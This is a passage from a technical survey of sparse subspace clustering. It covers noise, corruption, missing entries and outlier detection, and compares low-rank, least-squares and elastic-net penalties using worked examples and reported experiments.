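Shared anchor points impose a similar structure directly. In *Scalable and Robust Sparse Subspace Clustering Using Randomized Clustering and Multilayer Graphs*, Abdolali, Gillis and Rahmati (2018) allow nonzero coefficients only on a small set of well-spread anchor points, and combine the graphs from several such sets. On two subspaces with two-circle data, they report 75% accuracy for the standard method and 100% with 50 anchors out of 320 points. With so few anchors, most of a point's usual neighbours are unavailable, so it has to be represented by points farther away in the subspace.

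Anchors also help with near-duplicates. When two points are almost identical, the sparse representation of each tends to use only the other, which can leave the pair as a separate cluster. A well-spread set of anchors rarely contains both. However, each subspace needs at least $d+1$ anchors, and a sparser set covers the subspace's directions less evenly, which makes wrong edges more likely.

Affine self-expression can connect a group without an extra penalty if the solver finds a dense solution for a point strictly inside the group's convex hull. Li and colleagues proved that every such inner point has a dense solution, and that one dense solution is enough to connect the whole group, including corner points whose own solutions are sparse. ADMM usually finds these dense solutions, but each inner point also has optimal solutions that use at most $d+1$ points, so the result depends on the solver.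 The method also requires inner points, and scaling all points to length 1 removes them, because every point on a sphere is a corner of the convex hull. The two-circle points all have equal length, so none of them is an inner point.

Other methods, such as elastic-net and low-rank methods, change the penalty to get denser graphs. *Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2020) leaves out random data points when computing the coefficients, which in the limit has the same effect as adding a squared $\ell_2$ penalty.

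### How often subspaces split

The inventors of sparse subspace clustering reported that, in extensive experiments on synthetic and real data, the points of each subspace always formed a connected piece. In their simulations with four-dimensional subspaces, described earlier, clustering was perfect whenever the coefficients had no errors. This suggests that complete splits are rare when points are spread fairly evenly, but it is weaker evidence about how data with clumps or near-duplicates will behave. In language models, too, a single concept can be split over several regions of activation space.

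Abdolali and colleagues found over-segmentation in images of handwritten digits. An elastic-net method was 98% accurate on the digits 0 to 2, but only 63% once they added the digit 3. It split the 1s into two clusters and, because it could form only four, put the 2s and 3s together. The same method reached 97% on the digits 2, 3 and 5, so separating 2s from 3s was not the main difficulty.

The anchor method scored 98% on the digits 0 to 3. It was less accurate than the elastic-net method on the digits 2, 3 and 5, where it scored 88%, and on all ten digits, where it scored 90% against the elastic-net method's 94%. Standard sparse subspace clustering ran out of memory on all of these sets, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would split a digit. But the elastic net is designed to produce denser graphs than the $\ell_1$ norm alone, so the standard method is probably at least as prone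 to splitting as the elastic-net method.

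## Noise, corrupted entries and outliers

The guarantees for sparse self-expression assume that every data point lies exactly on its subspace, which is rarely true of real measurements. The method needs separate changes to handle noise (small errors in all of a point's entries), gross corruption (large errors in a few entries) and outliers (points that lie in none of the subspaces).

### Why exact reconstruction fails with noise

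Noise affects both the target point and the points used to rebuild it. If every point in $n$-dimensional space has independent random noise, fewer than $n$ points almost never rebuild another one exactly. In 100 dimensions, a point on a 5-dimensional subspace needs five others from that subspace if the data are exact, but 100 points if they are noisy, so the sparse solution the method looks for no longer exists. If there are fewer than $n$ other points, the program usually has no solution.

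In a simple example, the subspaces are the two axes of the plane, with two points on each. Both vertical points are at $(0,1)$, but noise has moved the horizontal ones from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.05)$ and $(1,-0.05)$. Rebuilding $(1,0.05)$ exactly from the other points requires adding 0.1 times a vertical point to the other horizontal point, which creates a wrong edge between the two subspaces.

The remedy is to allow some error in the reconstruction:

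$$\min_{c_i}\ \tfrac12\|x_i-Xc_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|c_i\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad c_{ii}=0 .$$

This is the LASSO, a standard method of sparse regression, and $\lambda$ controls how heavily the coefficients are penalized. In the example, any $\lambda$ between 0.095 and 0.997 links $(1,0.05)$ only to the other horizontal point. With a smaller $\lambda$, the solution uses a vertical point to reproduce the noise, and with a larger one, all the coefficients are zero.

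Soltanolkotabi and colleagues point out that the LASSO can remove wrong links when subspaces are close together, even if the data are exact. But in the earlier example of two perpendicular planes, the 15-degree point keeps its wrong links at every $\lambda$ small enough to give it any links.

### Choosing λ

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues call a nonzero coefficient a true discovery if it falls on a point from the same subspace, and a false discovery otherwise. A large $\lambda$ prevents false discoveries but leaves fewer true ones, and a subspace with too few links may split into several clusters. With exact data and no false discoveries, a point on a subspace of dimension $d$ has $d$ true discoveries. The researchers therefore look for the largest $\lambda$ that still gives between about $0.5d$ and $0.8d$ true discoveries.

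If the points have length 1 and spread evenly over their subspaces, this value is near $1/\sqrt d$. Rebuilding a point from only about $d/2$ others leaves an error whose size does not depend on $d$. The exact solution has no error, but the $\ell_1$ norm of its coefficients is about $\sqrt d$, so its objective value is about $\lambda\sqrt d$. If $\lambda$ were much smaller than $1/\sqrt d$, an almost exact solution would therefore have a lower objective value than one with half as many points. If $\lambda$ is too large, all coefficients become zero. This happens once $\lambda$ exceeds the largest inner product between the target and another point, which is at most about $\sqrt{(\log N)/d}$.

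Simulations on single subspaces of dimension 10 to 200 support this choice. The number of true discoveries was about $d/2$ at $\lambda=1/\sqrt d$ and about $3d/4$ at $\lambda=1/(2\sqrt d)$.

Soltanolkotabi and colleagues ran a harder test with 22 random subspaces in a 2,000-dimensional space. The subspaces' dimensions ranged from 10 to 200 and added up to 2,200, so the subspaces could not be independent. Each had five points per dimension, and the norm of the noise was about 0.3 times that of the signal. They solved the LASSO for 600 points, 100 from each subspace dimension. At $\lambda=1/\sqrt d$ they found no false discoveries and about $d/2$ true ones.

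In practice $d$ is unknown and may differ from point to point. The researchers estimate it from the data, in two steps for each point:

1. Find the coefficients with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm that rebuild the point to within an error of $2\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the length of the noise relative to the signal.
2. Solve the LASSO with $\lambda$ equal to 0.25 divided by that norm.

The factor 0.25 comes from the simulation, where the norm in the first step was close to $\sqrt d/4$. The rule still requires an estimate of $\sigma$. If all the subspaces have the same known dimension, one can skip the first step and set $\lambda=1/\sqrt d$.

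The two-step rule also did well on two recordings of a person performing seven or eight activities, such as walking, jumping and drinking. Each data point held 42 sensor measurements from one instant, and the goal was to cluster the points by activity. The rule misclassified 3.5% and 4.4% of the points, against 17.1% and 12.5% for spectral clustering on a nearest-neighbour graph. These are the lowest errors for each method over a range of settings. But the best $\lambda$ was within 25% of the value the rule gives. A method that corrects for the bias that noise adds to inner products had errors of 9.5% and 4.9%, and it worked best with a tolerance over 40 times its suggested value.

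Soltanolkotabi and colleagues proved that, for random points on fixed subspaces, the two-step rule with high probability makes no false discoveries at a given point and at least a constant times $d/\log\rho$ true ones, where $\rho$ is again the density of points. The number of true discoveries falls as $\rho$ grows because fewer neighbours are needed to reconstruct a point in a crowded subspace. The theorem requires $\rho$ to exceed a constant, $\sigma$ to be below another, and the affinity between subspaces to be at most a constant divided by $\log N$. The affinity condition is almost the same as without noise. Because these constants are unspecified, the theorem cannot be used to calculate how much noise is acceptable for a particular dataset.

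### Noise that need not be random

Wang and Xu studied the same program without assuming that the points or the noise are random. Their result extends the noiseless condition that the incoherence $\mu$ must be smaller than the inradius. Let $\delta$ be the length of the longest noise vector, $r_\ell$ the smallest inradius for subspace $S_\ell$, and $r$ the smallest over all subspaces. There is a range of $\lambda$ for which every point has links, all of them correct, if $\mu_\ell<r_\ell$ for every subspace and

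$$\delta\ \le\ \min_\ell\ \frac{r\,(r_\ell-\mu_\ell)}{2+7r_\ell}.$$

In the example of the two axes, the inradius is 1 and the incoherence is 0, so the theorem covers noise of length up to $1/9$. For the actual noise, of length 0.05, the theorem guarantees correct links at any $\lambda$ between 0.17 and 0.90, which is a large part of the range that works. The condition becomes stricter as the gap between inradius and incoherence narrows. With an inradius of 0.87 and an incoherence of 0.5, it allows noise of length only up to about 0.04.

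The proof again uses a dual certificate, but noise tilts the certificate out of the subspace. Carefully chosen errors could tilt it towards a point on another subspace and so produce a wrong link. The squared error term in the LASSO limits the length of the certificate's component outside the subspace, which keeps the certificate valid when the noise is small.

Because the theorem allows arbitrary noise, it also covers data that only roughly follow a union of subspaces. If a group's singular values fall gradually, one can treat the directions with the largest few values as the subspace and the rest as noise. The guarantee holds if at least one such split satisfies the condition, even if the user does not know which one.

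Wang and Xu obtained stronger results for random noise, because a random vector lies mostly outside any given low-dimensional subspace. For random points and random noise, their bound allows $\sigma(1+\sigma)$ to be of order $\sqrt n/d$, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on how close the subspaces are. The bound of Soltanolkotabi and colleagues allows a constant $\sigma$, so Wang and Xu's allows more noise when $d$ is below about $\sqrt n$ and less when $d$ is larger. In principle, the noise can be longer than the signal if $n$ is large enough. But with the constants in Wang and Xu's theorem for random subspaces and 100 points per dimension, noise as long as the signal requires $n$ to be about 77,000 for subspaces of dimension 4.

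Neither theorem covers the spectral clustering step, so over-segmentation, where one subspace is split into several clusters, remains possible even when every link is correct. Soltanolkotabi and colleagues expect that many correct links will connect the points within each subspace, as enough random edges would connect a random graph, but they did not prove it.

### Gross corruption

The squared error in the LASSO suits small errors spread over all entries. It handles a few large errors badly, because one entry that is off by 10 costs as much as 100 entries that are off by 1. Shadows and reflections in photographs cause errors of this kind, as do failures in tracking a point through a video. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore give such errors their own matrix $E$, separate from the noise $Z$:

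$$\min_{C,E,Z}\ \tfrac{\lambda_z}{2}\|Z\|_F^2+\lambda_e\|E\|_1+\|C\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=XC+E+Z,\ \ \operatorname{diag}(C)=0 .$$

The first term of the objective sums the squares of the entries of $Z$. The $\ell_1$ norm of $E$ favours solutions in which $E$ has few nonzero entries, though these may be large. The program remains convex.

The points used in a reconstruction have corrupted entries too, so the errors could pile up. If $e_i^0$ is the corruption in point $i$, the error left after the correct reconstruction is

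$$e_i=e_i^0-\sum_{j\ne i}c_{ij}\,e_j^0 .$$

When few coefficients are nonzero, the reconstruction error combines only a few sparse vectors, so it is also sparse. Suppose each photograph has 2,016 pixels, 20 of them corrupted, and one photograph is reconstructed from nine others. The corrupted pixels in these ten photographs cause errors in at most 200 pixels, about a tenth of the image. A combination of 200 photographs could have errors in every pixel, and $E$ would no longer be sparse.

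The weights must not be too small. A coefficient of size 1 on point $x_j$ can reduce the error term by at most $\lambda_e\|x_j\|_1$. If this is below 1 for every other point, the optimal solution uses none of them and the whole target goes into the error term. Elhamifar and Vidal therefore set $\lambda_e$ above $1/\mu_e$, where $\mu_e = \min_i \max_{j \neq i} \|x_j\|_1$ and $i$ indexes the target. They set $\lambda_z$ in the same way, with inner products in place of $\ell_1$ norms.

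They had no guarantee for corrupted data. Charles, Jalali and Willett (2017), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing and Corrupted Data*, studied a simpler version that measures the whole reconstruction error by its $\ell_1$ norm. They withdrew their analysis of this version after finding a mistake in their use of the inradius.

### Missing entries

The simplest way to handle missing entries is to keep only the coordinates known for every point, but few remain when there are many points. In a dataset of 100 points, if each entry is independently missing with probability 5%, only about 6 in 1,000 coordinates are known for every point. Elhamifar and Vidal also suggest filling the gaps with random values and treating those values as gross corruption, although this does not use the known locations of the missing entries.

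Charles and colleagues replace missing entries with zeros and run the LASSO. Each missing entry then acts as noise that exactly cancels the true value. For random points on random subspaces, they proved that the links are correct with up to about $n/d$ missing entries per point, apart from constants and a small dependence on density. Wang and Xu's bound allows only about $n/d^2$. For subspaces of dimension 10 in 1,000 dimensions, the two bounds allow roughly 100 and 10 missing entries. The method can be used without knowing which entries are missing, which helps when a zero is ambiguous, as in ecological records, where it may mean that a species was absent or that nobody recorded it.

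If the locations of the missing entries are known, comparing points only on the coordinates observed for the target works better than filling the gaps with zeros. Suppose the target lies on the line through $(1,1,1)$ and its third entry is missing. Filling that entry with zero gives $(1,1,0)$, which is not on the line. On the first two coordinates alone, the target is $(1,1)$, and scaling any complete nonzero point on the line reproduces it exactly. Dropping coordinates also discards known entries of the other points, but Tsakiris and Vidal (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing Entries*, proved that the benefit of a complete target outweighs this loss.

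### Detecting outliers by their cost

An outlier has no subspace from which a few points could rebuild it, so its coefficients are large. If an outlier $x$ of length 1 equals $\sum_j c_jx_j$, then taking the inner product with $x$ gives

$$1=\sum_j c_j\langle x_j,x\rangle\ \le\ \|c\|_1\,\max_j|\langle x_j,x\rangle| .$$

If $x$ points in a random direction, its inner products with the other points rarely exceed about $\sqrt{2(\log N)/n}$. The $\ell_1$ norm of its coefficients is therefore of order $\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor. For a point on a subspace of dimension $d$, the norm is at most of order $\sqrt d$ if the other points on that subspace are well spread.

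Soltanolkotabi and Candès use this difference to remove outliers before clustering. They solve the exact program for every point and discard those whose norm exceeds a threshold. When $N$ is more than about $2.7n$, the threshold is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{\log\gamma}},\qquad \gamma=\frac{N-1}{n}.$$

Their proof requires a threshold lower by a factor of $\sqrt e$, but they conjecture that this one also works.

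With $N_d$ points on the subspaces and $N_0$ outliers, the method finds every outlier with high probability if

$$N_0<\frac1n e^{c\sqrt n}-N_d$$

for some constant $c$. It also keeps every subspace point if those points are random on their subspaces and

$$N_0<n\,\rho^{\,c_2n/d}-N_d ,$$

where $c_2$ depends on the density $\rho$. Both limits allow far more outliers than data points when $n$ is large and $d$ is small. The theorem assumes that the outliers are uniformly random on the unit sphere and that the subspace points have no noise.

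As with the earlier theorems, the constants are very conservative. At high density, $c_2$ is about 0.0027. If the subspace dimensions add up to $2n$ and there are 100 points per dimension, the second limit allows as many outliers as data points only when $n$ is at least about 480 times $d$.

Simulations succeeded at much smaller ratios. Soltanolkotabi and Candès used subspaces of dimension 5, with as many outliers as data points. In 200 dimensions, both thresholds separated the outliers from the data points perfectly. In 100 dimensions only the conjectured threshold did, and in 50 dimensions it found all the outliers but also discarded a few data points. The conjectured threshold fell from about 4.0 in 200 dimensions to about 2.0 in 50, while the minimum $\ell_1$ norm for a subspace point depends mainly on the subspace dimension $d$, which stayed the same.

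### Detecting outliers with a random walk

Testing the ℓ1 norm of each point's coefficients can fail when outliers resemble one another. Two nearly identical outliers can rebuild each other with coefficients close to 1, so their ℓ1 norms are as low as those of subspace points. *Provable Self-Representation Based Outlier Detection in a Union of Subspaces* (You, Robinson and Vidal, 2017) instead examines which other points appear in each point's representation. The representation of a subspace point, or inlier, should contain only other inliers, while that of an outlier tends to contain both inliers and outliers.

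One outlier detection method keeps the direction of each link from a point to the points used to reconstruct it. A random walk follows these links, with probability proportional to the size of the coefficient. A walk that reaches an inlier cannot return to an outlier. The method starts a walk at every point, averages the probability of being at each point over many steps, and labels the points with the lowest averages as outliers. It uses averages because the probabilities at a single step may keep alternating instead of settling.

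For example, suppose two inliers use only each other in their representations, while two similar outliers put 95% of their coefficient weight on each other and 5% on the inliers. A walk that starts at an outlier has a 5% chance of moving to the inliers at each step, and it cannot return. Averaged over 1,000 steps, the probability of being at either outlier is less than 0.01, so the method detects the outliers even though their objective values may be low.

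Chong You and colleagues proved that the method identifies the outliers exactly, in the limit of infinitely many steps, under three conditions. Each inlier must be represented using only points from its own subspace, every inlier must be reachable from every other inlier in its subspace, and every set of outliers must have a link leading out of it. The outliers need not be random.

The condition on reachability is stricter than connectedness in the similarity graph, because walks must follow the direction of the links. On the two crossing axes from earlier sections, $(1,0)$ uses $(3,0)$, but no point uses $(1,0)$ unless all the points are first scaled to length 1. Without that scaling, no walk would return to $(1,0)$, and the method would label it an outlier. To reduce this risk, You and colleagues add a small squared $\ell_2$ penalty, which gives each point more links.

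They compared the two methods on photographs using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random outlier receives a more suspicious score than a random inlier. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Inliers | Share of outliers | Cost test | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of one person | 35% | 0.844 | 0.986 |
| Faces of three people | 15% | 0.848 | 0.985 |
| Objects from five categories (Caltech-256) | 50% | 0.774 | 0.913 |
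| Seven objects seen from many angles (Coil-100) | 15% | 0.991 | 0.996 |

The random walk did much better than the objective-value test on the faces, where the outliers were photographs of other people, whose directions are far from random. The objective-value test was already almost perfect on the objects seen from many angles.

In the experiments with faces and with objects seen from many angles, however, each additional person or object supplied at most one outlier, so the outliers had little chance to form closed groups, which also make the random walk fail. Twenty photographs of one unexpected person, for example, could lie near a subspace of their own and be represented using only one another. Their objective values would be low and no walk would leave the group, so both methods would keep them as another cluster.

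## Low-rank, least-squares and elastic-net alternatives

The $\ell_1$ norm is one of several penalties that can select the coefficient matrix $C$. Haeffele, You and Vidal (2020), in *A Critique of Self-Expressive Deep Subspace Clustering*, write the whole family as one problem:

$$\min_C\ \tfrac12\|X-XC\|_F^2+\lambda\,\theta(C).$$

Sparse subspace clustering uses the $\ell_1$ norm as the penalty $\theta$ and requires the coefficient matrix to have a zero diagonal. Other methods use the nuclear norm, the sum of squares, or a mixture of penalties. Their graphs are usually denser, so one subspace is less likely to split into several clusters. However, they also put more weight on points from the wrong subspace when the subspaces are dependent.

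### Low-rank representation

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Robust Recovery of Subspace Structures by Low-Rank Representation*, look for the coefficient matrix of lowest rank. They replace the rank with the nuclear norm, which makes the problem convex:

$$\min_C\ \|C\|_*\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=XC .$$

This program needs no constraint on the diagonal because the identity matrix, which reconstructs every point from itself, has nuclear norm $N$, while the minimum is the rank of $X$.

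The solution has the closed form $C=VV^\top$, where $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition with only the nonzero singular values kept, so that $V$ has one row per data point. The constraint $X=XC$ is equivalent to $V^\top=V^\top C$, which gives $VV^\top C=VV^\top$ for every allowed $C$. Multiplying a matrix by the projection $VV^\top$ cannot increase its nuclear norm, so no allowed $C$ has a smaller norm than $VV^\top$, which is itself allowed. Wei and Lin (2011), in *Analysis and Improvement of Low Rank Representation for Subspace segmentation*, proved that $VV^\top$ is the only minimiser. Costeira and Kanade had already used this matrix in 1998 to separate moving objects, under the name shape interaction matrix, so on exact data low-rank representation is equivalent to their method.

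If the subspaces are independent, $VV^\top$ is block-diagonal once the points are sorted by subspace; that is, all coefficients between different subspaces are zero. As in the proof for the $\ell_1$ norm, setting these coefficients to zero leaves a matrix that still reconstructs the data. Liu and colleagues add that this never raises the nuclear norm. Since the minimiser is unique, the coefficients must already have been zero.

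If the subspaces are dependent, $VV^\top$ cannot be block-diagonal because its rank is too low. Each block would need rank at least $d_\ell$ to reconstruct the points of its own subspace, so the whole matrix would need rank at least $d_1+\cdots+d_L$. But $VV^\top$ has the same rank as $X$, which is the dimension of the joint span and is smaller than that sum. This is true even when the angles between subspaces are wide and the sampling is dense. *Minimal Sample Subspace Learning* (2019) likewise concludes that low-rank representation recovers the true segmentation if and only if the subspaces are independent.

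The three lines at 0 and ±30 degrees, with two coincident points on each, are a small example of this. For a point on the middle line, $VV^\top$ has entries of 0.2 for the point itself and its duplicate, and 0.173 for each of the four points on the other lines, where the $\ell_1$ solution has zeros. The nuclear norm of $VV^\top$ is 2, lower than the 3 of the correct matrix, which has entries of 0.5 for each point and its duplicate.

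The nonzero coefficients between points from different subspaces may be small enough that spectral clustering still works. Liu and colleagues drew 20 points from each of eleven disjoint 20-dimensional subspaces in a 200-dimensional space, and found $VV^\top$ close enough to block-diagonal for accurate clustering. But these subspaces were only mildly dependent, since their dimensions added up to 220, slightly more than the 200 dimensions of the space.

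Within a block, the coefficients are usually all nonzero. Wang, Xu and Leng proved this in *Provable Subspace Clustering* for random points on independent subspaces that do not fill the whole space. Arian and Hamm note in *On Matrix Factorizations in Subspace Clustering* (2021) that general position alone does not guarantee it. For example, with the points $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ in a plane, the coefficient between the first two is zero, although both have links to $(1,1)$. The two-circle data, which the $\ell_1$ program splits in half, stay connected here. With $\delta=0.2$, the mean squared coefficient is about a sixth as large between circles as within a circle.

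### Outliers and noise in low-rank methods

For damaged data, Liu and colleagues add an error matrix $E$ and penalise the lengths of its columns $e_i$, one for each data point:

$$\min_{C,E}\ \|C\|_*+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^N\|e_i\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=XC+E .$$

Adding up lengths without squaring them favours solutions in which most columns are exactly zero, so the penalty suits data in which a few points are badly wrong and the rest are clean. If the fraction of outliers is below some positive limit that depends on the data, a suitable $\lambda$ recovers the $VV^\top$ of the clean points exactly, and the nonzero columns of $E$ mark the outliers. The matrix $C$ no longer equals $VV^\top$, but its columns span the same space, so Liu and colleagues build the graph from that space.

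In a test with 200 points on five 4-dimensional subspaces and 50 large outliers, every $\lambda$ from 0.16 to 0.34 gave exact recovery. When a tenth of the points in similar data were corrupted, those with errors about 0.7 times their own size kept links to their subspaces, while those with errors 3.5 times their size lost all their links, as outliers do.

Their guarantee for noise spread over all the points is almost uninformative. It bounds the distance between $C$ and the true $VV^\top$ by $\min(n,N)+r_0$, where $r_0$ is the rank of the clean data, but even the zero matrix is only $\sqrt{r_0}$ away from $VV^\top$.

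Noise also spoils the exact formula. If there are no more points than dimensions, noisy points are almost always linearly independent, and $VV^\top$ is then the identity matrix, which has no links at all. Low-rank subspace clustering avoids this by replacing the data with a cleaned version $A$. *Laplacian regularized low rank subspace clustering* (2016) lists six versions of the method for different kinds of data, including this one for noise:

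$$\min_{C,A}\ \|C\|_*+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|X-A\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad A=AC,\ \ C=C^\top .$$

For a given $A$, the smallest nuclear norm $C$ can have is the rank of $A$. Keeping a singular value $\sigma$ of the data therefore adds 1 to the objective, and dropping it adds $\alpha\sigma^2/2$. The solution keeps the singular values above $\sqrt{2/\alpha}$ and sets $C=V_1V_1^\top$, where $V_1$ contains the matching columns of $V$. This is equivalent to running PCA on all the data and then computing the shape interaction matrix. Wei and Lin's robust version also expresses the data through cleaned points, and *Relations among Some Low Rank Subspace Recovery Models* (2014) treats the two as forms of one method.

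### Least-squares regression

Lu, Min and colleagues (2014), in *Robust and Efficient Subspace Segmentation via Least Squares Regression*, doubted that low rank is what makes low-rank representation work. Their example has the points $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ on one axis and $(0,1)$ and $(0,2)$ on the other. Minimising the rank itself allows a solution that rebuilds $(1,0)$ as

$$\tfrac12(1,0)+\tfrac14(2,0)+1\,(0,1)-\tfrac12(0,2) .$$

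The last two terms cancel, so they contribute nothing but wrong edges between perpendicular lines.

Lu and colleagues then identified two conditions under which a penalty gives a block-diagonal solution when the subspaces are independent and the points span them. The penalty must not depend on the order of the points, and setting the coefficients between groups to zero must lower it unless they are already zero. The nuclear norm and the $\ell_1$ norm meet both conditions, but the rank does not. Elhamifar and Vidal had a similar theorem for every $\ell_q$ norm with finite $q$. It excludes the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest absolute coefficient, because setting smaller coefficients to zero does not change that value.

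The sum of squares also qualifies, and it is the easiest to minimise. Least-squares regression solves

$$\min_C\ \|X-XC\|_F^2+\lambda\|C\|_F^2,\qquad C=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top X .$$

If the diagonal of the coefficient matrix must be zero, a single matrix inverse, $D=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$, still gives every coefficient. The weight of point $j$ in reconstructing point $i$ is $-D_{ji}/D_{ii}$ for $j \neq i$.

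Without noise or a constraint on the diagonal, least squares and low-rank representation give the same matrix. *Rank/Norm Regularization with Closed-Form Solutions* (2012) shows that $VV^\top$ minimises every norm that depends only on the singular values, including the norms used by both methods. When the models allow for noise, the low-rank and least-squares approaches differ in how they handle small singular values. Low-rank subspace clustering multiplies each direction in $V$ by 1 or 0, while least squares multiplies it by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$.

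On the three lines, the exact least-squares solution with a zero diagonal gives each middle point a weight of 0.25 on its twin and 0.217 on each point of the other lines. Using the twin alone would give a sum of squared weights of 1, and spreading the weight lowers it to 0.25. Each outer point puts 0.667 on its twin, 0.289 on each middle point and −0.167 on each point of the opposite line. In the similarity graph, the edges from a middle point to the outer points have weight 0.505, slightly more than the 0.5 on the edge to its twin. Spectral clustering still separates the lines when the number of clusters is set to three, but only narrowly, because the third eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian is 1.14 and the fourth, whose eigenvector would separate the middle twins, is 1.20. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group.

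Even for independent subspaces, the guarantee covers only exact reconstruction. For two lines at 60 degrees with two coincident points on each, least squares with $\lambda=0.1$ gives each point on the correct line a coefficient of 0.469 and each point on the other line 0.015. The LASSO with the same $\lambda$ gives the points on the other line coefficients of exactly zero. If the subspaces are orthogonal, $X^\top X$ is block-diagonal and so is the least-squares solution, for any $\lambda$ and even with too few points to span each subspace.

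Lu and colleagues attribute the method's practical success to what they call the grouping effect, which is that similar points receive similar coefficients. For points of length 1, the coefficients of $x_i$ and $x_j$ in rebuilding a target $y$ satisfy

$$\frac{|c_i-c_j|}{\|y\|_2}\le\frac1\lambda\sqrt{2(1-x_i^\top x_j)} .$$

The $\ell_1$ program, by contrast, may give one of two near-duplicates a nonzero coefficient and the other zero. The bound is weak when $\lambda$ is small. For two points 2 degrees apart, it allows a difference of 0.35 at $\lambda=0.1$, but 7.3 at $\lambda=0.0048$, the value that worked best on their videos. Actual differences are usually much smaller, because the reconstruction error also shrinks with $\lambda$.

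The grouping effect also gives similar points from different subspaces nearly equal coefficients. If the outer lines are only 5 degrees from the middle one, the twin gets a coefficient of 0.2012 and each point from another line gets 0.2005.

### The elastic net

The elastic net mixes the two penalties. You, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Oracle Based Active Set Algorithm for Scalable Elastic Net Subspace Clustering*, solve for each point $x$

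$$\min_c\ \lambda\|c\|_1+\frac{1-\lambda}{2}\|c\|_2^2+\frac\gamma2\|x-Xc\|_2^2 ,$$

with the point's own coefficient fixed at zero. Here $\lambda$ lies between 0 (least squares) and 1 (the LASSO), and $\gamma$ sets how closely the combination must match $x$.

The elastic-net solution $c$ depends on the oracle point $\delta=\gamma(x-Xc)$, the scaled reconstruction error. A data point $x_j$ gets a nonzero coefficient exactly when $|\langle x_j,\delta\rangle|>\lambda$, and the coefficient's magnitude is $(|\langle x_j,\delta\rangle|-\lambda)/(1-\lambda)$. On the unit sphere, these points therefore lie in two opposite caps centered on the directions of $\delta$ and $-\delta$. You and colleagues call these caps the oracle region. A larger region gives more links between points in the same subspace but is more likely to contain points from other subspaces.

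For a middle point in the three-lines example, requiring exact reconstruction gives these coefficients:

| $\lambda$ | On the twin | On each foreign point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.217 |
| 0.5 | 0.366 | 0.183 |
| 0.7 | 0.521 | 0.138 |
| 0.866 or more | 1 | 0 |

You and colleagues proved that a solution is subspace-preserving if the absolute cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and every foreign point is at most

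$$\frac{r^2}{r+(1-\lambda)/\lambda} ,$$

where $\delta$ comes from solving the problem with own points only and $r$ is their inradius. On a line $r=1$, so the limit is $\lambda$ itself. The nearest foreign point has cosine 0.866, exactly where the wrong coefficients in the table vanish. When the points are less well spread the limit drops quickly: with $r=0.5$, it is 0.5 for the $\ell_1$ norm but 0.17 at $\lambda=0.5$. A more general version replaces $r$ with the cosine between $\delta$ and the nearest own point. Only the region around $\delta$ then needs good coverage, and anyone who knows the true groups can check the condition easily.

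The oracle region also leads to a fast solver, because removing points outside it does not change the solution. The solver works with a small active set of points:

1. Solve the problem using only the active set, and compute $\delta$.
2. Make the points inside the resulting region the new active set.
3. Stop if this adds no points, and otherwise repeat.

Each iteration lowers the objective, so no active set can recur and the procedure reaches the exact optimum in finitely many iterations. Chong You and colleagues initialized the active set from the largest coefficients of the least-squares solution and found two iterations sufficient for clustering.

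On 70,000 handwritten digits, the elastic net reached 93.8% accuracy in 28 minutes, while the $\ell_1$ norm with another active-set solver reached 92.5% in 1,350 minutes. On photographs of 100 objects, the elastic net reached 69.2%, against 53.8% and 57.1% for two $\ell_1$ solvers. Chong You and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the additional links, but the number of links alone cannot explain the gain on the photographs, because the elastic net used 6.3 points per reconstruction there and the less accurate $\ell_1$ solver used 7.0. They also tuned every method for its best accuracy, which requires the true labels.

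### Combining low rank and sparsity

Wang, Xu and Leng noticed that the videos on which the $\ell_1$ norm fails are often not those on which the nuclear norm fails. Their combined program minimises

$$\|C\|_*+\lambda\|C\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad X=XC,\ \ \operatorname{diag}(C)=0 .$$

They proved that the solution is subspace-preserving if every subspace satisfies

$$\mu(1+\lambda)<\lambda r .$$

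The incoherence $\mu$ is defined as before, but with the most favourable dual directions when there is a choice, and $r$ is the smallest inradius after leaving out one point. For large $\lambda$ the condition becomes $\mu<r$, as for the $\ell_1$ norm alone. With $\mu=0.5$ and $r=0.87$, the full condition requires $\lambda$ above about 1.35. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the condition can hold only if $\mu=0$, as it is for independent subspaces. A second sufficient condition replaces the inradius with a singular value, which makes the condition easy to compute when the groups are known.

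The simulations follow the same pattern. With six 10-dimensional subspaces in 50 dimensions, which are only slightly dependent, the nuclear norm alone gave nonzero coefficients between points in different subspaces. These coefficients disappeared once $\lambda$ passed a threshold. Just above that threshold, the links within each subspace were still denser than with the $\ell_1$ norm alone.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues merged two of the six subspaces into one of dimension 20, leaving five correct groups, and added only 10 new points to connect the 100 old ones. With the nuclear norm alone, wrong edges left no clear gap after the fifth eigenvalue of the Laplacian. With a heavy $\ell_1$ penalty, the gap was small because the merged subspace had almost split, so the sixth eigenvalue was also near zero. The gap was largest at about $\lambda=0.1$.

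### Which penalty suits which data

For independent subspaces, the dense penalties are the better choice if the points are clumped or strongly correlated. They keep the points in each subspace connected and need only a single matrix decomposition or inverse instead of $N$ separate optimization problems. Low-rank representation has a further advantage when whole data points are corrupt, because it penalizes errors column by column.

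Comparing rough estimates of $L$ and $d$ with the rank of the data is often enough to rule out independence. Sparsity is then the safer choice if the points are well spread. *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering* (2021), a comparison of methods, describes sparsity as the only kind of penalty with proven success on intersecting subspaces. For data that are both dependent and clumped, the elastic net or the combined program is a better choice, but each adds a second parameter that is difficult to choose without labels.

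## Subspace clustering with millions of points

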